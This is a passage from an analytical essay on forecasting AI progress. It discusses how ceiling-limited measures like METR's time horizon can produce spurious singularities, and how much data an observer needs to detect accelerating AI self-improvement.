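Changing the scale can create or remove a singularity if one of the measures has a ceiling. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe reliability. Suppose that a system makes an error in 10% of its working hours, and that engineers reduce this by two percentage points a year:

| Year | Hours with an error | Mean time between failures |
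|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 hours |
| 1 | 8% | 12.5 hours |
| 2 | 6% | 16.7 hours |
| 3 | 4% | 25 hours |
| 4 | 2% | 50 hours |
| 5 | 0% | infinite |

The error rate falls in a straight line, but the time between failures is one divided by the error rate, so it follows an exact hyperbola with a singularity in year 5. At that point the system merely becomes 100% reliable. Ord compares this with the first mathematical description of a black hole, which became infinite at the black hole's outer boundary. Physicists needed decades to establish that the infinity came from their choice of coordinates.

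Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like a time between failures. It could become infinite if a model never failed at the kind of task METR uses, however long the task. That would be a major achievement, but it wouldn't mean the model was infinitely intelligent. The model might still be poor at learning from a few examples, remembering what it learned or having original ideas.

This also weakens the time horizon as evidence for a feedback loop. In the table, the engineers make the same progress every year and get no help from the system they are improving, yet the result looks exactly like runaway growth. Distinguishing steady progress from a feedback loop would require examining how the improvement came about, or using another measure that has no ceiling.

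### How much data an observer needs

Li and colleagues calculate how soon an observer could tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth under almost ideal conditions. In their model, improvements to AI software arrive at random intervals, and each raises capability by the same percentage. If growth is steady, the average interval stays the same. If AI is speeding up its own development, each improvement shortens the average interval by a fixed percentage. The observer sees every improvement, knows the initial rate and the possible acceleration, and decides once, after a preset number of improvements.

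The table shows how many improvements the observer needs for a 5% risk of error either way. It again uses the illustrative growth exponent of 1.39, with capability initially growing at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months. The times are averages for the case where progress really is accelerating.

| Each improvement raises capability by | Improvements needed | Months until the decision | Months left until the singularity |
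|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% (doubling) | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The observer gets more warning when progress comes in small improvements. It takes many more of them to identify the curve, but they arrive much more often. If progress comes in tenfold jumps, the observer identifies the curve about eight days before the singularity.

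The number needed follows a simple rule. Let ℓ be the amount by which each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate. After k improvements the rate has shifted by kℓ, and the evidence from the next interval is roughly proportional to the square of that shift. Over n improvements, the total evidence is proportional to

ℓ²(1² + 2² + … + n²)

which is close to ℓ²n³/3. For a fixed level of confidence this total must reach a fixed size, so n is proportional to 1/ℓ^(2/3). With a 5% risk of error and a small ℓ, n is about 3.2/ℓ^(2/3). An acceleration one-eighth as strong therefore takes four times as many improvements to detect.

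Real observers are in a much worse position. If they don't know the initial rate, Li and colleagues' calculations suggest they need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though this is not yet proved. If they don't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of improvements guarantees a small error, because the acceleration could always be too weak to detect. An observer who repeats the test after every improvement also gets more false alarms than the table allows for. Nobody sees a clean list of effective improvements, and outsiders see new models, papers and test scores, often months after the work behind them.

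METR's record covers only about eight doublings of the time horizon, from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to the 16-hour limit. If each doubling were a single improvement, that would be too few even for Li and colleagues' ideal observer, who would need nine. The comparison is loose, since a doubling of the time horizon probably combines many smaller improvements and isn't necessarily a doubling of capability in Li and colleagues' sense. But a company that can see those smaller improvements should be able to detect an acceleration well before outsiders who have only the test results.

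Detecting the acceleration would still leave the date of a singularity very uncertain. Improvements arrive at random, so the range of likely dates narrows only in proportion to the average time left. Uncertainty about the returns to research makes the range much wider. Li and colleagues work through a case in which λ/β has a 90% chance of lying between 0.73 and 2.09. The chance of any singularity is then 74%. If one occurs, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years.

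Their test also compares steady growth with only one kind of acceleration. A positive result would not rule out one of Hanson's phase changes, a double exponential or the steep early part of an S-curve. World output, for example, has doubled about 15 times since 10,000 BCE. Roodman's data are clearly inconsistent with constant exponential growth, but they don't show which form the acceleration took. For AI, Ord suggests combining measurements of growth with evidence about its causes, such as whether the returns to better AI are rising or falling and how much further the generation time can shrink.
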